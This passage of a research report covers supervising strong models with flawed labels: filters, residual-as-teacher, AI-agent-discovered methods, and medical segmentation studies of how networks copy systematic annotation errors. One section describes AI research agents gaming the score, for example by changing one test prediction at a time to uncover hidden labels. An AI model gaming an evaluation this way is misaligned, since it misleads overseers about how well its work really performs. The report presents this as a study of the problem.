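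Some chess moves counted as failures were actually good. The researchers used Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human player, to examine moves that the filter classed as reliable but the dataset marked wrong. Stockfish often rated them above the official solution, and 66% led to a winning checkmate. Most fields have no equivalent of Stockfish to check whether the filter or the reference answer is wrong.

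The wrong labels that pass the filter are those where the internal activity behind them looks most like that of a correct answer, so they may well share a pattern that the student can learn. If the filter's own training labels contain a systematic error, it will learn to accept that error and reject correct answers. For example, a filter trained on labels from reviewers who overlook a certain security flaw would learn to accept labels with the same omission.

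Filtering can also remove most of the difficult problems. The filter for the smallest Qwen3 supervisor kept 239 of the 335 easiest olympiad-level problems but only 51 of the 1,847 hardest. This avoids many bad labels but leaves the student with almost no training on the hard problems, so it has to rely on what it learns from easier ones.

Another limitation is that the filter worked on new benchmarks only when the form of the task stayed the same. A filter trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing.

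### Residual-as-teacher

*Residual-as-Teacher* also requires correct labels, but uses them to estimate the student's errors instead of the supervisor's. The method needs source data with correct labels and target inputs without labels. The teacher, which plays the part of the supervisor, then works in a loop with the student:

1. The student makes predictions on the source data. Comparing these with the correct labels gives its errors, or residuals.
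2. The teacher trains to predict the residuals from the inputs.
3. The teacher estimates the student's residuals on the target inputs.
4. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of these estimates from the student's target predictions.
5. The student retrains on the adjusted predictions, with a penalty that keeps it simple, and the loop begins again.

Suppose a teacher learns the right pattern but always predicts half the correct value. If the correct value is 10, it predicts 5, and a student trained to match it also learns to predict 5. More data from the same teacher would not correct this error.

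In the loop, a student that starts at 0 has a residual of −10. The teacher again estimates only half of it, −5, so subtracting the estimate moves the student to 5. The next residual is −5, the teacher estimates −2.5, and the student moves to 7.5. After ten rounds, the student is within 0.01 of the correct value. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias now slows the correction instead of setting the final answer. This example leaves out noise in the source labels, which the student's penalty has to control.

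The paper proves that the two approaches differ for kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that can fit curves. In the proof, the teacher has a fixed bias that more data doesn't remove, and the source and target inputs are distributed differently. The error of a student that matches the teacher stays above some constant, however large the sample. With suitable tuning, the loop achieves the minimax-optimal rate, which means that its error shrinks with more data at the fastest rate any method can guarantee in the worst case.

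In simulations, the student was a network with 128 hidden units, and the teachers included boosted decision trees, an over-penalised kernel method and a network with 10 hidden units. Students that matched their teachers tended to reproduce the teachers' distortions, such as a curve that was too flat, while the loop gradually corrected these distortions. The researchers also tested the method on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, with source and target images distributed differently, and report that those results support the theory too. Neither experiment involves a language model supervising a larger one.

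The teacher must still be able to detect some of the student's errors. Suppose the teacher, like the supervisor in the earlier example, has no features that correlate with sarcasm. If the student misjudges only sarcastic reviews, and overrates as many as it underrates, the teacher's best estimate of the student's error is zero for every review, so the loop doesn't correct the mistakes. The teacher's estimates can also be wrong for kinds of input that the source data don't cover.

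The method's main limitation for overseeing advanced AI is that it needs correct labels. If the source labels contain a systematic human error, the loop marks the student's correct answers as mistakes and trains it to make the same error. A developer with reliable source labels could also train the student on them directly, so the loop is more useful when those labels cover different kinds of input from those the student will work on.

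### Methods found by automated researchers

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could invent better methods themselves. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each started with a different research direction and shared their findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat-reply task in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

The human researchers scored 0.23 by tuning existing methods, including plain training and training on confident labels. The agents could invent new methods and submit predictions for scoring any number of times. The comparison shows how much better the agents' methods scored, but not what people could have achieved with the same freedom and number of attempts.

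Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods:

| Method | PGR | Treatment of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | 0.93 | gives more weight to labels that match a pattern in the student's internal activity |
| Noise model | 0.78 | combines each label with the student's initial opinion |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | keeps labels that fit the student's representation of similar examples |
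| Two-stage curriculum | 0.68 | starts with the supervisor's most confident labels, then adds the rest |
| Learnability | 0.62 | softens labels that the student finds hard to learn |

The method that scored 0.93 first searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that could represent which reply is better. This search uses no labels, only the principle that the verdict should reverse when the two replies swap places. The method then uses the weak labels to determine which end of the pattern means "better". The student trains briefly on examples whose labels mostly agree with the pattern.

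After that, the algorithm makes small random changes to some of the student's parameters and moves towards the changes that make its answers confident and consistent. Let p be the probability that the student prefers reply A when A comes first, and q the probability that it prefers B when B comes first. The score for each pair is

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

If the student prefers A with a probability of 0.9 in both orders, then p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and the score is 0.8. If it instead prefers whichever reply comes first with a probability of 0.9, then p and q are both 0.9 and the score is 0.16. The score therefore penalises a bias towards the first reply, but not a bias towards long replies, since a student that prefers the longer reply with a probability of 0.9 in either order also scores 0.8.

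The noise model starts from the untrained student's preference and estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on examples of each kind. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor chooses B in 70% of cases where B is better and 30% where A is better, Bayes's rule gives A a probability of

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

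The new label still favours A, but less strongly. If the supervisor's choice were no better than a coin toss, the probability would stay at 0.8. The student trains on these revised labels, and its new predictions help improve the estimates of the supervisor's errors. But if the student and supervisor are both biased towards long replies, the calculation makes the biased label more certain.

Overlap density and the learnability method are better suited to random errors than to systematic ones, because both could discard or soften isolated mistakes while keeping consistent ones. Overlap density favours labels that are predictable from the student's representation and shared by similar examples. If a supervisor marks every long answer as wrong, and the student represents length clearly, the resulting false labels meet both conditions. They are also easy to learn, so the learnability method would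 tend to leave them unchanged.

### Transfer and attempts to game the score

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on checking maths answers and code, changing only the methods' settings. Both worked on maths, but only the best-performing method worked on code. The other failed because it depended on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code than on maths.

They also tried the noise model on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful replies. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they had not drawn out its knowledge well, because they asked only for an immediate choice of A or B. Letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal, but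 they didn't test this.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with better supervision:

- In maths, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct.
- In coding, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, since some models were right more often. They also ran the code against tests of their own.
- They trained models with many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.
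- They changed the prediction for one test example at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

The researchers had removed all correct labels from the agents' working environment, but the scoring system still gave information about those labels. Capping submissions prevented this only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. They developed methods only on the chat-reply task, partly because it was harder to game.

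The agents could score their methods an unlimited number of times, so the test set also helped them choose methods and the 0.97 may be too high. The transfer to maths and code is better evidence that at least one method works beyond a single dataset. But the search relied on correct labels, so nobody could run it on a task where people don't know the correct answers, though they could try a method found elsewhere.

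### When the label and the student disagree

The methods differ most in what they rely on when a weak label differs from the student's prediction. The last column leaves out the correct labels used to train the supervisor.

| Method | What settles the disagreement | Correct labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | the label | none |
| Confidence loss | mainly the student's current answer, after the early part of training | none |
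| Bootstrapping | the label, which comes from a stronger model in each round | none |
| Trust filtering | a model trained to recognise the supervisor's mistakes | about 1,000 for a usable filter, many more for the best one |
| Residual-as-teacher | correct labels, which the teacher extends to new inputs | a labelled source dataset |
| Consistency search with evolution | the student's internal pattern and consistency | none for training, but scored trials to find the method |

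Relying on the student makes sense if it is much more knowledgeable than its supervisor, as the largest students were on OpenAI's language tasks. It is riskier if the student's initial beliefs are weak, as with Sonnet 4's preferences, or if the student has already learned the supervisor's error.

It also can't help where the student and supervisor agree on a wrong answer, as supervisors and ceiling models often did on the 15 language datasets. The ceiling models made these mistakes even after training on correct labels for other questions, so a student's prior knowledge is unlikely to correct many of them.

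Correct labels can expose a shared mistake, but only on questions that someone can answer reliably. A filter or teacher then has to apply the correction to questions that nobody can check. *Trust Functions* is somewhat encouraging, because a filter trained on one maths benchmark remained useful on harder problems. But the researchers could verify the answers to those problems, and the filter kept few of the hardest ones. None of these experiments tests whether a filter can recognise a kind of mistake that the people who labelled its training data consistently overlook.

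## What segmentation networks learn from inaccurate outlines

In medical imaging, researchers can test directly whether a network copies the errors in its training labels. They distort correct masks in a known way, train a network on the distorted masks and score it against the originals. Most studies of this kind use artificial errors, and the network is no stronger than the labeller, who is usually an expert. These studies can show which errors a network copies, but not whether a more capable network would copy fewer.

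### Distorted outlines of brain tumours

In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) trained four networks on MRI slices from BraTS 2017, a public collection of brain tumour scans, using 7,729 slices with a tumour and 8,475 without. The networks are now old, but few later studies compare consistent and inconsistent errors so directly.

One of the four networks learned only from images with masks. The other three could also learn from images without masks. The autoencoder also learned to reconstruct its input image, the "mean teacher" network learned to match a running average of its own earlier versions, and GenSeg learned to turn images of diseased brains into healthy-looking ones and back.

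The table gives the fall in Dice score relative to the same network trained on correct masks.

| Distortion of the training masks | Loss of Dice score |
|---|---|
| Random warp, mild | none measurable |
| Random warp, unrealistically strong | 4–6% |
| Constant shift of 5 pixels | about 10% |
| Constant shift of 30 pixels | about 53%; 27% for GenSeg |
| Left half of every tumour removed | 5–8% |
| Random rectangle removed, always large | less than for the left half |
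| Random rectangle removed, any size | none measurable |

To warp the mask, the researchers laid a grid of nine control points over it and moved each point a random distance, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels in the mild version and 20 in the strong one. The large rectangles were at least half the width and half the height of the box around the tumour.

The averaging argument predicts most of this order. Suppose a network marks a pixel as tumour when most training masks do so for similar pixels. Random warps move the border outwards about as often as inwards, so the majority label still changes near the true border. A constant shift misplaces the border in the same way in every mask, so adding more masks does not correct the error.

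The argument also applies differently to the two kinds of rectangle. A rectangle at least half as wide and half as tall as the box always covers the centre of the box, so it removed the middle of the tumour from every mask. If the smaller rectangles had independent edge lengths spread evenly between zero and the full box, they would cover the centre only 48% of the time, and other parts less often. Each pixel would then be correct in most masks. Vorontsov and Kadoury say that all three kinds of cropping removed half the tumour on average, but these smaller rectangles would cover only a quarter of the box on average. They may have done no measurable harm partly because they removed less.

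The random errors were also unusually easy to average away. The researchers drew a new distortion each time they loaded a mask, once per epoch, so the network trained on many versions of the same outline. A real annotator normally draws each outline once. The repeated distortions may explain why warping had no effect even when only about 1% of patients had masks, because the network could still average over many versions of each mask.

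### Why removing half the tumour did so little harm

Removing the left half of every tumour is a highly consistent error, yet it lowered scores by only 5–8%. A network that copied this error exactly would outline half of each tumour and score 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, a loss of one third. If missing tissue was the only additional error, the networks outlined roughly 85–90% of the tumour, even though the masks covered only half.

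One likely reason is that the two halves look alike. To copy the error, a network must find the middle of each tumour and treat similar tissue differently on either side of it. To copy a shift, it needs only one simple rule, such as marking a pixel if the tissue 5 pixels to its left looks like tumour. Similarly, in the language experiments with equally accurate label sets, students learned some patterns of error much faster than others.

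The training loss may also have helped. All four networks were trained to maximise a version of the Dice score. Suppose a mask marks 50 of a tumour's 100 pixels and the network can't predict which 50. Outlining all 100 gives a Dice score of 100/150, or 0.67, against that mask. Outlining 50 of them at random gives 0.5 on average. The network therefore does better on its faulty training masks by outlining the whole tumour. Vorontsov and Kadoury did not try other losses, which might have given different results.

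A third possibility is that the error was less consistent than intended. The researchers took their training procedure from an earlier paper in which images were flipped at random. If they flipped each image together with its cropped mask, the missing half would sometimes have been on the right. Flips would also have made the constant shift less consistent, so a fully consistent shift could have a larger effect than the one in the table.

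### GenSeg's resistance to large shifts

GenSeg lost about as much as the others when the masks were 5 pixels out of place, but only about half as much at 30 pixels. Vorontsov and Kadoury did not test why, but GenSeg's design suggests an explanation. It is described in *Towards semi-supervised segmentation via image-to-image translation* (Vorontsov, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019).

GenSeg divides its internal description of a diseased brain into features that healthy brains also have and features that only the tumour adds. One decoder (a part of the network that turns features into an image) uses the shared features to produce a healthy version of the brain. A second decoder produces the difference between that version and the original image. This difference has to appear where the tumour actually is, even if the mask marks the wrong place.

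The second decoder also draws the tumour mask, using the same layers except for the final one, with different normalisation settings. Training on a shifted mask therefore pushes the shared layers towards the wrong position, while training on the image pushes them towards the right one. In the 2019 settings, the mask loss had a weight of 0.01, compared with 50 for reconstructing the image. This ratio exaggerates the difference because the two losses are on different scales, but the masks may still have had fairly little influence on the shared layers.

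Learning from images is not enough by itself, since the autoencoder did that too and still lost about 53% at 30 pixels. But the autoencoder only had to reproduce whole images, which doesn't require separating tumour from healthy tissue, and it drew its masks with a separate decoder. Vorontsov and colleagues also built a version of GenSeg with a separate mask decoder, which did almost as well as the shared-decoder version when trained on correct masks for 1% of the data (Dice scores of 0.77 and 0.79). Training the separate-decoder version on shifted masks would show whether sharing the decoder provides the protection.

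GenSeg was also given correct labels showing which images contained a tumour. If a labeller missed whole tumours and marked those scans as healthy, both the outlines and the image labels would be wrong.

### Random errors that still do harm

Random errors can evidently also do a lot of damage if they are large and the network is trained on them again in every epoch. In another test, Vorontsov and Kadoury shuffled the masks of some patients before training, so that each image kept the same wrong mask throughout. This hurt the supervised network far more than discarding the same share of the data. They count this as a biased error, but in this report's terms it is closer to a random one, because nobody could predict from a scan which mask it had received.

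Heller and colleagues found that even small random errors at the border can be harmful. They distorted liver masks from CT scans in three ways. "Natural" errors moved points on the outline in or out by random distances. "Choppy" errors moved the two ends of each row of the mask separately, making the border jagged. A third kind flipped voxels at random throughout the image. The researchers adjusted each kind until the masks had a chosen Dice score against the originals, then trained three networks five times on each set. The table shows the results for U-Net, the standard design for medical segmentation, which scored 0.913 when trained on the original masks.

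| Error in the training masks | Masks at 0.95 | Masks at 0.90 | Masks at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.888 | 0.819 | 0.752 |
| Choppy | 0.893 | 0.832 | 0.806 |
| Random voxels | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.918 |

With random voxel errors, the network became more accurate than its worst masks, as students in weak-to-strong experiments usually do. An isolated wrong voxel has many correct neighbours, so a network can average out such errors even within one image. With the largest natural errors, the network was less accurate than the masks it learned from. Masks with equal Dice scores therefore produced networks whose scores differed by almost 0.17.

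The natural errors resemble the random warps, which did little harm to the tumour networks. Heller and colleagues do not say whether they redrew the errors during training. If each mask kept the same distortion, the network had fewer versions to average over, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies. They also used different organs and training losses. Together, the studies suggest that random border errors are fairly harmless only when the network has enough independent examples of them.

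Vorontsov and Kadoury left open how much of the disagreement between real annotators is systematic. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) gives a partial answer for coronary arteries in CT scans. The errors it detected in existing masks varied systematically with the vessel's direction, size and brightness. All three are visible in the image, so a network could learn errors that depend on them.

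### The habits of a labelling process

Nichyporuk and colleagues found that networks learned differences in annotation style that nobody had introduced deliberately. They used brain scans from six clinical trials of multiple sclerosis, in which experts had corrected lesion masks drawn by an automatic method. They reprocessed all the scans in the same way, which left almost no difference in brightness between trials, and trained a separate network on each trial's data.

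Each network had learned its own trial's way of drawing lesions. On new scans from one trial, the network trained on that trial scored 0.742, while the other five scored between 0.646 and 0.693. The trials fell into two groups that matched different versions of the labelling pipeline. The form of the disease did not explain the grouping, since the two trials of secondary progressive disease were in different groups. Nichyporuk and colleagues conclude that the pipeline, particularly its automatic method, was the likely cause. If so, that method's way of drawing lesions was still present in the masks after experts corrected them, and the networks learned it.

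A network trained on all six trials had six times as much training data, but did worse than the single-trial networks on five of the six test sets. The scans didn't show which style the reference mask would have, so the network learned a compromise between the styles. The researchers then gave each trial its own scaling and shifting parameters in an otherwise shared network, which beat all six single-trial networks. On the same scans, switching to another trial's parameters could lower its score from 0.787 to 0.694.

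That switch shows that a network can learn a labelling habit separately from the general appearance of lesions. It does not show which habit is correct, and there may be no single correct border in this case. In *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020) instead assume that each image has one true mask and that every annotator deviates from it in a characteristic way.

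The method trains two networks together. One estimates the true mask, and the other estimates how each annotator would change it, pixel by pixel. An annotator who draws too generously, for example, would have a high probability of marking healthy pixels near the border as diseased. Combining the two estimates should reproduce that annotator's actual mask. Many pairs of estimates could do this, so the training also favours those in which the annotators are as unreliable as the data allow.

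This worked better than standard ways of merging masks, especially when annotators disagreed a lot. The method relies on that disagreement. Its supporting theory assumes that annotators are, on average, more likely to choose the right class for a pixel than any wrong one. If they all draw the border 2 mm too far out, the assumption fails for the pixels in that 2 mm band, and the method would have no basis for identifying the shared error.

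### Newer and pretrained networks

Recent results seem to conflict on whether consistent errors matter. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net on ultrasound images of the heart. The systematic errors they tested included shrinking every outline and labelling the heart's muscular wall as part of the chamber inside it. These did more harm than random errors, but the network remained fairly accurate when up to half the images had them.

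However, the researchers had chosen the affected images at random, so although the type of error was consistent, nothing in an image predicted whether its mask contained the error. The averaging argument implies that the network would learn the correct outline as long as most masks were correct.

Their attempt to repair the masks during training supports this explanation. Every five epochs, they replaced suspicious masks with the network's own recent predictions. The shrunken masks had a Dice score of 0.52 against the originals. The repair raised this to 0.87 when one in eight masks had been shrunk, 0.72 when a quarter had, and only 0.54 when half had. The network's predictions became less useful as replacements as the error became more common. Islam and colleagues say that annotation errors typically affect less than 10% of data. That may be true of occasional slips, but an automatic labeller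 could make the same error on every image.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) made the labelling error depend on a visible trait. They took masks for 30,000 photographs of faces, left the men's masks unchanged and shrank some or all of the women's. The student was a U-Net built on ResNet-34, an image network already trained on other pictures. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover.

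| Share of women's masks shrunk | Gap in IoU between men and women, against correct masks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 17.0 points |
| 100% | 21.0 points |

The gap tripled once most of the women's masks were wrong. When all of them were wrong, the network's outlines of women matched the shrunken masks with a Dice score of 0.97, while its outlines of men stayed accurate. Pretraining therefore did not stop the network from learning to outline women too tightly.

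The direction of the error also mattered. In a smaller experiment with half the women's masks distorted, shrinking the masks produced a gap of 10.7 points, enlarging them produced a gap of 3.7, and mixing inward and outward errors produced a gap of only 1.0. This agrees with the older finding that errors in opposite directions largely cancel, although each figure comes from a single training run.

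Training methods designed for random errors didn't help. With half the women's masks shrunk, generalised cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues' more forgiving penalty, left a gap of 6.6 points, compared with 5.5 for ordinary training. The researchers also tried Zhang and colleagues' method, treating the men's and women's masks as if they came from different annotators. It made almost no difference, but each photograph had only one mask, and the method was not designed for annotators who each label a different kind of image.

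The gap did shrink when the network was given the group of each training image and then set to outline everyone in the men's style. It fell from 5.5 to 0.5 points, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all the women's masks were wrong. The network could thus apply much of what it had learned from the men's masks to women. But this method requires knowing, or correctly guessing, which group has the better masks.

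### Whether larger pretrained models copy less

These experiments give little reason to expect pretraining alone to remove consistent errors. Parikh and colleagues also tested SegFormer, a pretrained network with a more recent transformer design. With half the women's masks shrunk, it had a gap of 7.3 points, while a smaller ResNet-18 had a gap of 7.9. The differences between models can't be attributed to size, because the designs differ and the researchers describe the ResNet-18 model as underfitted. All three models are small by current standards, with tens of millions of parameters or fewer. A proper test would train several sizes of one large pretrained model on the same consistently wrong masks.

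The cell images in the same study provide a less artificial test, because human annotators had outlined the same cells in two styles, one tight and one about 4% larger. Parikh and colleagues created an artificial link between tint and outline size by tinting some images and pairing them with the larger outlines. The network learned to draw larger outlines on tinted images, producing a gap of about 4 points against the tight masks.

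*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examined automatic masks of breast tumours whose quality already varied with the patient's age. Training on these masks amplified the difference even when every age group was equally represented. However, age explained only about 1% of the variation in mask quality, so most of the errors must have had other causes.

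*Good Enough?* (Jaus, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) used only errors made by real models. It replaced the masks in four collections of abdominal CT scans with the output of seven networks, including TotalSegmentator and MedSAM, a large pretrained model that outlines whatever lies inside a given box. On one collection, MedSAM's masks had an average Dice score of only 0.57 against the originals, partly because it works slice by slice. The best masks scored 0.84.

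New networks trained on these masks and used directly were generally more accurate when the masks were better. The network trained on the best masks scored slightly below those masks. Mask quality mattered less for the largest collection, which had 5,200 scans. The study reports averages over whole organs, so it can't show which of a labeller's errors the network repeated.

The results changed when the researchers used the faulty masks only for initial training and then fine-tuned the networks on separate, carefully labelled scans. Networks that started with MedSAM's poor masks ended up about as accurate as those that started with much better ones. In their smaller experiment, Parikh and colleagues also reduced the gap from 10.7 points to 0.5 by fine-tuning on correct masks. Their results list 200 of these masks, but their description of the method mentions 1,000.

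Another approach is to have a pretrained model repair the masks during training. *Sam-Correction* (2026) does this with SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, and needs no additional correct masks. It beat existing methods overall, but another method restored the outlines better on the most inaccurate masks of lung nodules. *Sam-Correction* suggests that SAM performs poorly when a mask departs too far from the texture of the image. The method also uses the network being trained to direct SAM to part of the image, so a network that has already learned a consistent error could direct SAM to the wrong part.

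## What experts fix and miss when they correct a model's outlines

A model that repairs training masks can make the same error it is meant to correct, so dataset builders often ask experts to make the corrections. The expert typically scrolls through the slices of a scan with the model's mask drawn over it, looking for errors. They erase the mask where it covers the wrong tissue, paint in tissue the model missed and accept the rest. Moving a border can take several brush strokes on every slice, while accepting it takes no effort.

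An error can survive this session for three reasons:

| Reason | What happened | What might remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | the expert never noticed it | more time, or a prompt to check that place |
| Tolerated | the expert noticed it but judged it too small to matter | a stricter standard |
| Anchored | seeing the mask changed the expert's own view of where the border is | outlining the structure without seeing the mask |

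Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first suggestion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. This bias can lead a reviewer to overlook an error or to accept a misplaced border as correct. Tolerating an error, however, can be sensible when time is short. In all three cases the border stays the same or hardly moves, so you can't tell from the corrected mask alone why the error remains.

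### A leak and a border 1 mm too far in

In a hypothetical example, a model outlines a spherical organ with a radius of 60 mm on 100 scans and draws every border 1 mm too far in. On 20 of the scans, the outline also leaks into a neighbouring organ, which adds 10% of the organ's true volume. An expert removes all 20 leaks and leaves the other borders unchanged.

With the border error, the mask covers (59/60)³ of the organ's volume, or about 95.1%. The mask's Dice score is still 2 × 0.951 / (1 + 0.951), or about 0.975. On a scan with a leak, the score is about 0.927.

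| | Average Dice score | Average volume compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model's masks | 0.965 | 2.9% too small |
| After the expert removes the leaks | 0.975 | 4.9% too small |

The correction raises the average Dice score but moves the average volume further from the truth, because the leaks had offset part of the missing volume. All 100 masks now contain the same error and no other. A network trained on them would probably learn to draw the organ too small, just as networks learned other consistent errors.

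The expert has good reasons to fix only the leaks. A leak crosses into another organ, and a few strokes remove it. An error of 1 mm is roughly one pixel wide on the prostate scans in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), where pixels measured 0.82 to 0.97 mm. To correct it, the expert would have to redraw the border on every slice that shows the organ, which is about 40 slices if they are 3 mm apart.

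*Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* calls uniformly small outlines clinically acceptable because they are straightforward to correct. A tool that expands the whole mask by one pixel could fix the error in seconds. This reasoning makes sense for a draft that someone will check before treating a patient, but it is less reassuring for training labels, because the expert has to notice the error before correcting it, and it can be easy to overlook.

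### When the starting outline is wrong

Researchers can measure how much error experts remove by giving each expert several drafts of the same structure. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, with 13 physicians and scans from people with bladder cancer. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff adjust the treatment to the patient's anatomy on the day, and an algorithm carries the target outline over from an earlier scan. The target includes the tumour and nearby tissue that might contain microscopic cancer, so its border doesn't always follow a visible edge.

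The researchers searched 213 treatment sessions for places where two algorithms had put the border more than 5 mm apart. They selected 13 places from ten sessions, all near landmarks such as bone, so they could work out the correct position by aligning the two scans locally. Over three sessions, each physician corrected the drafts from both algorithms and a copy of the earlier outline. The physicians could see the earlier scan with its reference outline beside the new one, but they didn't know which method had produced each draft.

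In 151 of 169 pairs (89%), the draft that started further from the correct position was still further away after correction. If the physicians had corrected both drafts equally well, this would have happened about half the time. On average, about 70% of a draft's error remained. The physician who corrected the most still left 43%, while another removed essentially none. Physicians with more than two years of experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less error than newer colleagues, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

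The physicians made the larger change to the worse draft in 119 of the 169 pairs, so they probably noticed many of the errors but didn't move the border far enough. The remaining error grew with the starting error, which tolerance alone doesn't easily explain. If the physicians had stopped whenever a border came within, say, 3 mm of where they thought it belonged, the remaining error would have been about the same for all bad drafts. Anchoring would make the remaining error grow this way, but so would fixing some errors completely and missing others, and the averages don't distinguish between the two.

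Combining the physicians' corrections helped little. The consensus outline for each draft kept about 62% of the draft's error, not significantly less than a typical physician's outline did. Merging outlines cancels individual mistakes, but these physicians had started from the same draft, and their outlines shared much of its error.

These figures come from places where the algorithms disagreed badly, so they don't describe a typical stretch of border. Over the rest of the surface, the two drafts were usually about 2 mm apart, and about 75% of that difference remained after correction. The researchers had no correct position for those parts. The physicians also didn't outline any targets from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more accurate without a draft.

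### Edited masks and masks drawn from scratch

Arjmandi and colleagues did make that comparison. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand on CT scans. Two months later, they corrected a commercial network's outlines of the same patients. A panel of three experts then agreed on a reference outline for each structure. The table gives Dice scores for the prostate.

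| Outline | Agreement between the two oncologists | First oncologist against the panel | Second oncologist against the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's, unedited | – | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Network's, corrected | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn from scratch | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

When the two oncologists started from the network's outlines, they agreed more with each other but slightly less with the panel. Their corrected outlines were more accurate than the network's but less accurate than the ones they drew by hand, as anchoring would predict. The losses of 0.03 and 0.04 were small but statistically significant. The corrected outlines also tended to be too small in the middle of the prostate, where the hand-drawn ones tended to be too large.

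This didn't happen with the bladder or the heads of the thigh bones. The network's outlines of these already overlapped with the panel's by more than 0.9, and after correction they were about as accurate as hand-drawn outlines, sometimes slightly more so.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted outlines they considered good enough. When the researchers made a new treatment plan for each outline, every plan met the hospital's criteria, so the small errors may not have mattered much for treatment. But a small error that is acceptable for one patient can be harmful in a training set if every outline has it. The study is also limited because it had only two participants, and they always outlined manually before correcting the model's outlines.

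Other comparisons found no significant loss of accuracy. In *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting*, eight experts outlined lung tumours from scratch or edited an existing outline without being told whether a network or a clinician had drawn it. Outlines drawn from scratch had a median Dice score of 0.70 against those used in patients' care, and edited network outlines had a median of 0.69. Editing took 5.4 minutes, compared with 15.5 minutes from scratch. The experts' results also varied less when they edited, and this difference was significant on a measure of how well the surfaces matched.

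*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* used blind grading instead. Four radiation oncologists judged whether pelvic outlines were acceptable or needed correction. The outlines came in 96 pairs, each with one edited automatic outline and one drawn by hand. The oncologists accepted both outlines in 81 pairs, only the edited one in eight, only the hand-drawn one in four, and neither in three. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39), and the researchers say the sample was too small to reveal any bias that was present. A grader looking for faults may also miss the same small border error as the person who edited the outline.

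### A test of AI-assisted labelling with a bias check

The same weakness affects a study designed to guard against automation bias. In *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used CT scans from 57 injured patients with bleeding in the chest, abdomen or pelvis. They trained an nnU-Net for each type of bleeding on 77 to 253 earlier scans outlined by hand. An experienced radiologist then edited the networks' masks of the 57 new scans. For comparison, the same radiologist outlined every scan from scratch and corrected outlines by a trained medical student, with at least two weeks between sessions.

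A second radiologist, with 15 years of experience in trauma imaging, graded the masks from 1 to 9 without knowing where they came from.

| Mask | Radiologist's median time | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's, from scratch | 602 seconds | 7.8 |
| Student's, edited by the radiologist | 193 seconds | 7.7 |
| Network's, unedited | – | 7.8 |
| Network's, edited by the radiologist | 69 seconds | 8.4 |

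Editing the network's masks was almost nine times as fast as starting from scratch, and it produced the highest grades. Editing helped more when the network's masks were worse. For chest bleeding, where the network had the fewest training scans, editing raised the average grade from 7.3 to 8.5. For pelvic bleeding, where it had the most, the average grade was 8.5 with or without editing.

Dreizin and colleagues propose three conditions for using edited masks as reference labels. Editing should be faster than drawing from scratch, the edited masks should get better grades than human ones, and a blinded expert should struggle to tell the network's masks from human masks. Their masks met all three conditions, and the grader misidentified the source in 12 of 18 patients. They argue that the higher grades for edited masks rule out harmful automation bias.

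The grades are good evidence about visible errors. For example, the grader noticed places where the radiologist had left out blood, though the grader wrongly blamed the network. But the grader judged each mask by eye, without an independent outline for comparison. Masks with every border 1 mm too far in could probably meet all three conditions.

Evidence still suggests that a network's draft can improve on a human outline. In earlier work on pelvic bleeding, a network correctly marked small areas that the expert had missed in the training masks. It also left out a piece of bladder wall that the expert had wrongly included. Human slips like these are largely random and can average out in training. Human outlines of bleeding can also be inconsistent. In a study of abdominal bleeding, repeated outlines by the same person overlapped with an average Dice score of only 0.70.

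The quality of the draft may explain much of the difference between these results. The grader rated the unedited bleeding masks as highly as the radiologist's own, whereas the prostate network performed much worse than both oncologists. If people leave much of a draft's error in place, whether correcting it is better than starting from scratch may depend on how good the draft is.

### Three readers who started from the same mask

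A shared draft can raise agreement between reviewers without making any of them more accurate, though researchers often use agreement as a measure of quality. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026) reports a large rise in agreement on photographs of the back of the eye from people with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's small blood vessels.

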